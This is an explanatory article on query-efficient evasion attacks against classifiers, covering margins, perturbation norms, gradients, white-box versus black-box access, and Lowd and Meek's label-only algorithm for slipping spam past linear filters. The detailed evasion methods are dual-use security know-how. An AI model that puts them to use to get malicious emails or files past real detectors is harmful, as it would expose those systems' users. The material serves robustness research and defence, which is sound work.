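# Query-Efficient Evasion Attacks on Classifiers: Which Features to Change and How to Count Queries

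## What an evasion attack changes and what it leaves alone

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a trained classifier assign it to the wrong class. The change is usually small, such as a faint pattern over a photograph or a few different words in an email. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. Much of the published work uses attacks to measure the robustness of classifiers on public image collections such as MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that an attack that succeeds with a small change gives an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, while a lower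 bound requires a proof.

How well an attack works depends largely on which parts of the input it changes and how often it must query the classifier to find them.

### Scores, labels and the margin

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers called features. In a greyscale image, each pixel's brightness is one feature, so an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. The classifier uses these to compute a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. A neural network, which is a stack of simple functions with many adjustable numbers (weights), typically computes raw scores (logits) first. The softmax function then turns the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities.

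The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Suppose a network classifies a handwritten 3 and assigns a probability of 0.60 to "3", 0.30 to "7", and the rest to the other digits. The margin is 0.30. If an altered version of the image gets 0.42 for "3" and 0.47 for "7", the margin is −0.05 and the network has misclassified it. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the margin has the same sign for logits and probabilities. Its size differs, so two papers' margins are comparable only if both use the same kind of score. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, define the attacker's objective as the highest other score minus the score of the true class. This is the margin with its sign reversed, so raising the objective lowers the margin by the same amount.

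The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. Crossing it changes the label. With only two classes, one score is enough. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector of malicious files as a function g that labels a file legitimate when g is negative and malicious otherwise. An attack that stops just past the boundary succeeds, but a defender could undo that result by shifting the threshold slightly, so the paper's attack keeps lowering g for as long as its limits allow.

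### The model stays fixed

An evasion attack is made against a classifier that has already been trained, called the target model. The attack does not change the model's weights, so Carlini and Wagner leave them out of their notation.

Other attacks do change the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, which damages the model trained on them. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.

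| Attack | Training data | Weights | Input at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | untouched | untouched | altered |
| Data poisoning | altered | learned from the altered data | usually untouched |
| Model poisoning | usually untouched | altered directly | usually untouched |
| Backdoor poisoning | altered | learned from the altered data | altered with a trigger |

In a typical backdoor attack (the last row), someone adds a small patch to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The classifier learns to associate the patch with that label, so adding the patch to a new image causes the error. That final step looks exactly like evasion, but it falls outside the definition because it works only if the attacker has already influenced the weights through the training data.

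Evasion is harder to distinguish from an attack on the training data when a model keeps learning from what its users send. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which updated itself continuously. An email to such a filter is a test input when it arrives and may become training data soon after. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see, leaves continuously updated models out of its classification. Experiments on a frozen model avoid this difficulty.

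The "components" that an attack chooses to perturb are therefore features of the input, such as pixels, words or table columns, not neurons, layers or weights. The attack picks features by their influence, which is how much changing a feature moves the target model's output towards a different class. Influence depends on the weights, so the attack has to learn something about the model to estimate it, but it doesn't change the weights.

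### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Let x be the input, δ the change, f the classifier and c(x) the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives the altered input any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x + δ) = t, where t is a particular wrong label the attacker chose in advance. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, but with a thousand classes a targeted attack can be much harder, and some targets can be much harder to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a randomly chosen target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

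Terms for the two goals vary. Biggio and Roli call them "error-generic" and "error-specific", and use "targeted" only for attacks aimed at particular samples or users.

Both definitions depend on the true label, which creates two complications. First, a model misclassifies some inputs before any attack. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attack that can pick the easiest wrong label needs no change on the remaining 20% of inputs. A success rate should therefore count only inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Second, a change might alter what the input actually shows. Suya and colleagues observe that the attacks in their survey implicitly assume c(x + δ) = c(x), meaning that the change leaves the true label the same. This is usually true, but in one demonstration by Biggio and colleagues, the attack turned a "3" into something close to a blend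 of "3" and "7" because they had added a term that rewards resemblance to the other class. It is debatable whether a classifier that labels such an image "7" has made a mistake.

### How large a change: norms and the perturbation budget

Studies cap the size of the change so that the true label stays the same. The cap is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size. Three norms are the most common. The l0 norm counts how many features changed. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature.

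Take an image of four grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Altered | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change | 0 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |

Two pixels changed, so the l0 size is 2. The l2 size is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = √0.25 = 0.5. The l-infinity size is 0.4. This change fits an l0 budget of 2 but exceeds an l-infinity budget of 0.25, even though half the image is untouched.

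The choice of norm determines which changes an attack can make. Under an l0 budget, the attack must find a few features worth changing but may change each by any amount, so researchers call it a sparse attack. Under an l-infinity budget, it may change every feature a little. For example, Carlini and Wagner made a large ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1/255 on the scale above. Each pixel in a colour image holds three numbers. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of the three changes, so counting features instead could give a figure up to three times as high for the same image.

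None of these norms measures how noticeable a change is to people, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which comes closest. Some studies use other measures. For example, Biggio and colleagues capped the sum of all brightness changes (the l1 norm) in their images of digits at 5,000 grey levels, the equivalent of turning about 20 pixels from black to white.

### Gradients, forward passes and backward passes

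A large change in an arbitrary direction often leaves the classification unchanged. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed this with a small network trained on MNIST. Carefully chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every digit in the set, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. The chosen changes had more influence on the network's output, and the standard tool for finding such changes is the gradient.

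A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature increases slightly while the others stay fixed. Suppose the four-pixel image starts with a margin of 0.4, and the gradient of the margin there is (0.1, −1.0, 0.5, 0.2). Brightening pixel 2 lowers the margin fastest. The change in the table adds 0.3 to pixel 2 and subtracts 0.4 from pixel 3, so the margin changes by 0.3 × (−1.0) + (−0.4) × 0.5 = −0.5. This takes the margin to −0.1 and moves the image across the boundary. The arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a neural network, it is an approximation that gets worse as the change grows.

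Computing a gradient takes two runs through the network. The forward pass starts from the input and works through the layers to the scores, as in ordinary use. The backward pass starts from the output and works back through the same layers, multiplying the rates of change it meets on the way (the chain rule of calculus). Biggio and colleagues write out the result for a network with one hidden layer:

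∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ · δₖ(1 − δₖ) · vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from feature i to hidden unit k, δₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the final score. The factors g(1 − g) and δₖ(1 − δₖ) are the slopes of the network's S-shaped functions at the output and at unit k. Each term in the sum corresponds to one path from the feature to the output. A single backward pass computes these derivatives for all features. Without a backward pass, an attacker could estimate them for an MNIST digit by changing each pixel slightly in turn, which takes 785 forward passes, one for the original image and one for each pixel.

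Training also uses a backward pass to compute how the error depends on the weights, and the training program then adjusts the weights. An evasion attack instead uses the gradient with respect to the input and adjusts the input.

A gradient near zero shows only that tiny changes to a feature barely affect the classifier's output, and larger changes may still matter. When Biggio and colleagues attacked neural networks that detect malicious PDF files, their basic method stalled after a few steps on most files because the networks' output was almost flat far from the decision boundary. This made the networks look robust. When the attack was also steered towards regions full of legitimate files, it evaded detection far more often.

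### From spam filters to image networks

The earliest work dealt with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed in 2005 by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get an email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade, and as late as 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported a PDF detector against which their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. Biggio and Roli later attributed this low rate to the attack, which suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. In work first published in 2013, Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient instead and evaded nonlinear detectors too. The same year, while trying to understand what deep image networks learn, Szegedy and colleagues found that barely visible changes could make those networks misclassify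 images, and coined the term "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness to the networks' largely linear behaviour and used that explanation to derive a fast way to produce such examples. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still listed a model that resists evasion and keeps its accuracy as an open problem.

### Why the number of queries matters

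A tester who has the model's weights can work out which features matter by running a backward pass. Others see only the model's outputs, so they have to submit inputs and compare the outputs. Each input submitted is roughly one query.

Queries take time and sometimes money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that a commercial image classifier charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that price, an attack using a million queries would have cost about $2,400 for a single image, and a robustness test needs hundreds or thousands of images.

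Comparison is the other reason for a tester to count. Two attacks may both fool a model on 95% of test images, one with 500 queries per image and the other with 50,000, and the success rate alone would hide the difference. Studies therefore set a query limit. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines it as the most queries an attack may spend on one input before the attempt counts as a failure. (The paper's own term is "query budget", which is easy to confuse with the perturbation budget; the two limits are independent.)

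Defenders can limit and monitor queries. Evans (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, assumes that every query carries some cost or risk of detection for the attacker. Many attacks submit long runs of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom do, and *You Only Query Once* (2021) mentions that a defender could simply lock out anyone who sends slight variations of one image more than a set number of times. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, criticize researchers for testing models in isolation, without anyone monitoring the traffic. In their experiments, the probing that precedes an attack was clearly distinguishable from normal use, and simple detection techniques could stop existing attacks before they began, though they concede that such techniques may not suit every application.

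## White-box, black-box and the cases between them

Researchers sort evasion attacks first by what the attacker can see of the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do neither and must rely on the model's outputs, on other models, or on both. "White-box" is a fairly precise term, but "black-box" covers everyone from an attacker who receives every class score for unlimited inputs to one who gets a single attempt and sees no output.

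### Where the line falls

In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) define white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture (how the layers fit together) and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Everything in between is "gray-box", including an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.

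An attacker who has a model's architecture and weights can compute the gradient with respect to the input without ever seeing a training example. Someone who knows only the architecture can't. For evasion, it therefore makes more sense to separate white-box from black-box attackers by whether they have the weights. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) do this in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, so an attacker who holds some of the training data but not the weights still counts as black-box. Eykholt and colleagues exclude that attacker because they define a black-box attacker as someone who knows neither the weights nor the training data.

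An experiment can be black-box even if the people running it could read the model's weights, as long as the attack never does. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, for example, used a pretrained network as its target and restricted access to it to match each situation being studied.

### Four assumptions behind "black-box"

Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks in their survey by what each one assumes about the attacker. They used four dimensions:

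| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Can the attacker query the model before the final attempt? | No; yes |
| What does the model return? | The label; the top k scores; all scores |
| How closely does the attacker's data match the target's training data? | No overlap; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| How much data does the attacker have? | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

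Some attackers cannot query the classifier interactively. For example, someone trying to get a malicious file past a filter on a victim's computer can send the file but never sees the filter's response to earlier drafts.

The quality of an attacker's data depends on how closely its distribution matches that of the training data. An attacker who has never seen a training image still has complete overlap if their own images come from the same source and carry the same set of labels. Quality and quantity can vary separately. A few photographs of faces, taken in the same setting as a face recognition model's training images, match well but are too few to train on. For an attacker studying a medical image classifier, the whole of ImageNet provides plenty of images, but they match the training data poorly.

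Feedback matters only if the attacker can query, so there are four combinations of queries and feedback. Combined with three levels of quality and two of quantity for the attacker's data, they make 24 situations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. These 12 include every situation in which the attacker has plenty of data that matches the target's only partly or not at all, which they consider perhaps the most realistic case. Their search ended in 2023, so later work may have filled some of these gaps.

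Pretrained models complicate the data dimensions, because an attacker with no images can still benefit from data overlap by downloading a public classifier whose training data closely resembled the target's. Suya and colleagues therefore treat pretrained models as a sub-axis. They record the attacker's own data as insufficient and rate data quality by the downloaded model's training data. The overlap matters when interpreting results, because attacks that work well between two ImageNet models can be much less successful without it.

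Older classifications combine some of these assumptions. Mahmood and Rathbun divide attacks into transfer, score-based, decision-based and "non-traditional", where the last group is defined by unusual limits on the perturbation rather than by access. They classify P-RGF as score-based, although it also uses a surrogate model. Suya and colleagues would call it a hybrid, and comparing it with an attack that has only the scores would be unfair to the score-only attack.

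### What the model sends back

The three kinds of feedback differ in how much they reveal about the margin. Take the earlier example of a handwritten 3 with a margin of 0.30:

| Feedback | Answer | What the attacker learns about the margin |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 0.60 for "3", 0.30 for "7", and so on | It is exactly 0.30 |
| Top score only (k = 1) | "3", 0.60 | It is between 0.20 and about 0.56 |
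| Label only | "3" | It is positive |

The range in the second row follows from the probabilities adding up to 1. The other nine digits share 0.40, so the highest of them gets between 0.40/9 (about 0.04) and 0.40. Some services return scores that don't add up to 1, so the top score doesn't limit the others in this way. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* gives Google's image classifier as an example.

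The same 2018 work measured how much the feedback mattered, using targeted attacks on InceptionV3, an ImageNet network, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05. With all scores visible, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top score, it succeeded on 93.6% and needed a median of 49,624. With only the label, it succeeded on 90% and needed a median of 2.7 million, although this test used 100 images instead of 1,000. Removing the top score therefore raised the median about 54-fold. These figures describe early, related methods by one team and don't establish the minimum number of queries an attack needs.

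Some systems fall between the second and third rows. For example, a photo app may return several labels in order of confidence but without scores. The 2018 work counts this as "label-only", whereas the hard-label category of Suya and colleagues covers only the single predicted label. A ranked list lets a targeted attacker track progress, since the target label can rise from fifth place to fourth before it reaches first.

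"Top-k" can also describe the attacker's goal. In *GSBAᴷ* (2025), the attacker sees the scores of all classes and has to change the top K labels. A top-K attack in this sense has a harder goal, but the attacker doesn't get less feedback.

### Four hard cases

A model with public weights is white-box to anyone who downloads it, even if its owner also offers it through an interface that returns only labels. Other parts of the system may still be hidden, such as a step that processes each image before the classifier receives it. A black-box model can also become white-box if its weights leak by accident. Eykholt and colleagues describe how a misconfigured server exposed the facial recognition company Clearview AI's source code and credentials, which would have let an outsider download information about its models.

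An attacker can have a model running on their own machine and still have only black-box access to it. For example, a company may run its model on a customer's machine inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. The customer can submit inputs and read the answers but can't compute gradients. Suya and colleagues use this as their clearest example of unlimited queries, because the owner doesn't charge for or monitor each one. An attack's query count then matters much less than its running time.

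The most awkward case is an attacker who has a near-copy of the target model. The attacker can compute exact gradients, but only for the copy. This is nearly as good as white-box access if the copy's decision boundaries almost match the target's, but otherwise the crafted inputs may fail to transfer. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers at Silent Break Security trained a proxy for the spam filter of Proofpoint, an email security company that had been attaching its model's scores to email headers. They call this gray-box. The scheme of Suya and colleagues describes it more informatively, as black-box with interactive queries and score feedback, plus whatever data the researchers gathered. Suya and colleagues also found that giving an older attack the same surrogates as a newer one could reverse the two attacks' published ranking, so a comparison has to state which attacks use a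 copy.

The last case is a model that returns only its top score. This hardly restricts an untargeted attack, because as long as the model still labels the image "3", the top score is the score for "3", and the attacker can see whether each change lowers it. A targeted attack is harder. If the attacker wants the label "8", a change that raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.05 is progress, but the attacker can't see it because the model still returns only the score for "3".

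### An attack that ignored the score and won

The 2018 attack gets around this problem by starting from a real image of the target class, so the target label already ranks first. It then gradually moves this image towards the original while keeping the target label among those returned. It estimates gradients from the visible score using natural evolution strategies (NES), which adds random noise to the image and compares the results. When Suya and colleagues surveyed the field, this was the only attack designed for top-k feedback.

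Suya and colleagues built a second attack from the Square Attack, a strong attack for models that return all scores. The Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that brings the attack closer to its goal. The adapted version also starts from an image of the target class and works back towards the original. The one substantial modification was to the threshold used to decide when to shrink the perturbation. The NES attack uses a fixed threshold on its loss (the quantity it tries to reduce), but this worked badly with random squares, so they replaced it with a threshold that starts at 1 and halves whenever ten steps in a row fail to produce a useful smaller perturbation.

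They then ran targeted attacks with only the top confidence visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. The adapted Square Attack clearly outperformed the NES attack as the number of queries grew, but a label-only attack called SignFlip mostly beat it. SignFlip also keeps the target label on top but ignores the confidence score.

Despite this result, the best possible attack with the top score is at least as good as the best possible attack without it, because anyone who receives the score also receives the label and can run SignFlip. But the extra information helps only once someone has found a method that exploits it. Experiments compare the attacks that people have written, and researchers had written dozens of label-only attacks and only one for top-k feedback. In the 2018 measurements the order was reversed, and the attack that used the top score needed far fewer queries than the one that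 used labels alone.

Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, attacks that used all the scores almost always succeeded, while the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time. This fits the view in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) that score-based attacks are generally stronger than label-only ones. The top-k experiment was preliminary, and Suya and colleagues expect that a better attack could use the top score to outperform label-only attacks, though their own attempts had little success. When testing a model, it makes sense to include attacks designed for less access than the attacker has, because a model that returns its top score and resists the NES attack may still be vulnerable to the label-only SignFlip attack.

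### Which access should a robustness test assume?

White-box tests are the norm in research on defences, although few outsiders can read the weights of a commercial model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard justification, which is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. It holds that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about how it works except a small secret such as a key. They add that the defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and that nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input can meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

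A model's weights are hard to replace effectively and hard to keep secret. Replacing them means retraining, and the new model may well share the old one's weaknesses, since adversarial examples often transfer between models. Queries can also reveal a good deal about a model, and if the model is simple enough, an attacker can use them instead of the weights.

There is also a logical argument. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out for language models, but it applies equally to image classifiers:

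accuracy under the worst possible change ≤ accuracy under a strong white-box attack ≤ accuracy under a black-box attack

The first inequality holds because an attack may miss changes that would have worked. The second holds because an attacker with more access can do everything an attacker with less access can. A white-box test therefore gives a cautious estimate of what black-box attackers can do, while a black-box test may miss weaknesses.

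Eykholt and colleagues, who criticize white-box testing, give an example of the gap. They attacked two versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. One was trained normally and the other with adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. The white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and trims the change back to the budget after each step. The black-box attack was the Square Attack.

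| Accuracy | No attack | Square Attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.07% | 42.67% | 2.25% |
| Adversarial training | 82.60% | 81.32% | 51.59% |

PGD fooled the second model on nearly a third of all test images, while the Square Attack fooled it on almost none. Part of the difference may come from how long each attack ran, because when Eykholt and colleagues let both continue until they succeeded, both did so on all 100 images tried.

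The second inequality depends on the attack being strong. A gradient attack can stall and make a model look robust, as happened with the PDF detectors of Biggio and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues therefore reject evaluations that only run existing attacks with their default settings, and insist on attacks adapted to the defence. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) studies a defence that is supposed to work by making gradients less useful, so its evaluation also includes an attacker who crafts examples on an ordinarily trained surrogate and another who only sends queries. Without these attackers, a high score could mean only that PGD was poorly suited to this defence.

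Eykholt and colleagues argue that white-box results overstate the danger to real systems. Their example is a 2023 attack on a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse with white-box access to the detector and knowledge of some or all of the access log. They ask how a nurse would get hold of a model that the IT department presumably runs, and how the nurse would hide experiments with it. Even the weaker version of the attack assumes knowledge of 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 entries, whereas a physician who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140. If an attacker did have such access, the hospital would have a more serious security problem than a vulnerable classifier.

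They also think the standard has distorted research. Reviewers expect a new defence to withstand an attacker with full access, unlimited queries and knowledge of the defence, but they ask much less of a new attack. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. The count fits their explanation, but it would also fit the simpler one that attacking these models is much easier than defending them.

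A study of actual attackers, described by NIST, supports the reply more directly. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimization. *RobustBlack* (2024) adds that adversarial training is enough to stop most of the leading black-box attacks, which researchers had mostly tested on small, undefended models with large perturbation budgets.

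Recent work often accepts that white-box access is unrealistic but runs the white-box test anyway. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns detectors of network intrusions, which outsiders can't query. It calls white-box access highly unrealistic in this setting but adopts it on the grounds that a model that survives harsh conditions should do better in milder ones. The evaluation uses only three standard gradient attacks, which weakens that inference. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, makes a similar argument but also tests it. Its model lost less performance under two query-based attacks than under PGD with 1,000 steps. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box evaluation also became so common partly because researchers published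 their models and defences openly.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate two research purposes that this dispute tends to mix up: finding vulnerabilities in real systems and understanding robustness scientifically. They want papers to state which purpose they serve and readers to judge them accordingly. Assessing the risk to a particular spam filter requires knowing what its attackers can see, how many queries they get and who is watching. But a test of whether a training method makes classifiers robust should give the attacker full access to the model, since secrecy can hide a weakness without removing it. Rando and colleagues accept that secrecy and layers of protection have kept users safer, but warn that the same secrecy prevents outsiders from testing whether the underlying model has improved.

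## Linear classifiers: the best feature to change and the queries needed to find it

Influence is easiest to study in a linear classifier, where a feature's influence per unit of change is its weight and is the same for every input. In a deep network, it varies between inputs. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) uses linear classifiers to work out which feature an attacker should change and how many queries it takes to find it, with a spam filter as the main example.

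### The cheapest input that gets through

In this analysis, the classifier labels each input malicious or legitimate, and it "flags" the inputs it labels malicious. The attacker can submit any input and see only its label, which is called label-only access. Each submission is a membership query. The attacker also knows what the features are and starts with one flagged input and one labeled legitimate, such as a spam email and an ordinary one.

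Studies of image classifiers usually fix a perturbation budget and ask whether an attack can succeed within it. Lowd and Meek look instead for the cheapest change that works. They measure cost from a base input xᵃ, the version the attacker would most like to use (for a spammer, the email with the best sales pitch). The adversarial cost of any other input x is

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the amount that changing feature i by one unit adds to the adversarial cost. For example, removing the product's name from an advert might add more than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the adversarial cost is the l1 norm of the change. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among the inputs the classifier lets through.

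The attacker must find an input at or near that cost with a polynomial number of queries. This number can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the starting inputs. This isn't always possible. Suppose a filter accepts exactly two inputs and the attacker starts with the one that has the higher cost. The attacker could find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. If all inputs have the same cost, the attacker needs no queries, because the legitimate input already in hand is as good as any other.

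### Weight divided by cost

A linear classifier flags an input x when its weighted total w·x is above a threshold T, where w is the list of weights. An attacker with a flagged input has to lower the total by the gap, |w·x − T|. If features can take any value, the attacker can do this by changing feature i alone by gap/|wᵢ|. This costs aᵢ × gap/|wᵢ|, where aᵢ is the cost per unit of change in feature i. This cost is lowest for the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ.

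Take three features and a gap of 3:

| Feature | Weight | Cost per unit | Weight ÷ cost | Change needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Feature 3 is the best feature to change. Lowering the total by 1 has a cost of 0.5 through feature 3, 1 through feature 2 and 2 through feature 1, so feature 1 is the worst choice even though it has the largest weight. Combining features doesn't help, because any reduction made through another feature would have a lower cost through feature 3.

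This depends on features having no limits and on costs adding up. A pixel can't go darker than black, so an attacker would change the pixel with the best ratio as far as possible, then move on to the next. If cost were the l2 norm, with the same cost per unit of change for all three features, it would be better to spread the change in proportion to the weights. Changes of about 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29 would close the gap with an l2 size of 0.65, while changing feature 1 alone would require a change of 0.75.

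### Measuring weights with yes-or-no answers

An attacker who sees only labels has to infer the weights, and each label reveals only which side of the threshold an input is on.

Lowd and Meek's algorithm begins by finding one feature with a nonzero weight. It changes the flagged input's features one at a time to match a legitimate input's. The two inputs end up identical, so the label must flip at some point, and the feature whose change flips it has a nonzero weight. With n features, this takes at most n queries. The direction of the change gives the weight's sign. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no labels, so the algorithm can set the size of this weight to 1 and measure the others relative to it.

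It then runs a binary search on the same feature, halving the interval between a flagged and an unflagged value until it has an unflagged input almost on the boundary. Moving the feature back by one unit gives an input with a gap of almost exactly 1.

From this input, the algorithm runs a line search on every other feature. It changes the feature in growing steps until the label flips, then uses binary search to find the point where it flips. A feature that has to move t units to close a gap of 1 has a weight of size 1/t. In the example above, if feature 1 is the starting feature, its weight of 4 is rescaled to 1. Feature 2 has to move 4 units and feature 3 has to move 2, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.5. Dividing the three weights by their costs gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, the same order as in the table. If a very large step in either direction leaves the label unchanged, the algorithm treats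 the weight as zero. The costs determine how large that step must be, since a feature with a small enough weight can't have the best ratio.

Finally, the algorithm picks the feature with the highest ratio and runs one more line search on it from the base input. The result has a cost of at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any precision ε the attacker chooses.

The number of queries per line search grows only logarithmically with the precision and with the ratio between the weights. Suppose there are 1,000 features and each search takes 20 queries. Finding the starting feature takes up to 1,000 queries, approaching the boundary takes about 20, measuring the other 999 weights takes about 20,000, and the last search takes another 20. The attack therefore uses almost all its queries to measure the weights of features it never changes.

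### Features that are only present or absent

Many spam filters record only whether a word appears in an email. Each feature is therefore 0 or 1, so the attacker cannot measure its weight by changing it gradually. Adding or removing a word changes the label only if the rest of the email already puts the total close enough to the threshold. For some words no such email exists, so adding or removing them never changes the label.

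Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word ever matters is NP-complete, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. One of these is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. They proved the result by turning any subset-sum problem into a classifier.

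For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11, the filter has three words with those weights, a fourth word with a weight of 0.5, and a threshold of 11. An email containing the words weighted 3 and 8 scores exactly 11, which is not over the threshold, but adding the fourth word raises the score to 11.5 and gets the email flagged. If the target and threshold are 10 instead, the fourth word never makes a difference, because no selection from 3, 5 and 8 adds up to 10 and the nearest totals are 8 and 11. Deciding whether the fourth word matters is therefore the same as solving the subset-sum problem. All the weights are known here, so white-box access wouldn't remove the difficulty.

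The attacker can still do well without settling the matter for every word. Lowd and Meek count each added or removed word as one change to the ideal spam message, and treat all changes as equal. Their algorithm starts from the legitimate email, which differs from the spam in many words, and undoes every change it can without getting the email flagged. It also tries to replace two changes with a single different one. When neither step works any more, the email has at most twice as many changes as necessary.

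To see why, suppose the changes must lower the total by 12, the best solution does this with three changes, and the algorithm has stopped with seven others. At least one of the three must contribute 4 or more. If every pair among the seven also contributed 4 or more, three pairs would reach 12 and the algorithm would have undone the seventh change. Some pair must therefore contribute less than 4, and the algorithm could still replace that pair with the strongest change from the best solution, so it can't have stopped. The full proof also deals with changes that the two solutions share.

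### The spam-filter experiment

Lowd and Meek tested a more efficient version of this algorithm on two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, both common kinds of linear text classifier. The filters were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate, and they used almost 290,000 features. In each run, the simulated attacker could change only words from a fixed list. Lowd and Meek did 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list.

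| Words available | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 commonest words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 commonest words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
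| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The solutions were better than the theory guarantees. In every row the median cost was within 17% of the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it.

Reducing the list from 23,000 words to 1,000 cut the median number of queries by a factor of 10 or more, but the attacker had to change more words, especially against naive Bayes. The random words did about as well as the most common ones, which suggests that the attacker needed fewer queries because there were fewer words to test, and that the choice of words mattered little.

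The maximum entropy filter took fewer changes and fewer queries to evade. Lowd and Meek attribute this to its having more large weights, which meant that a smaller set of changes was enough and the algorithm had fewer changes to try removing.

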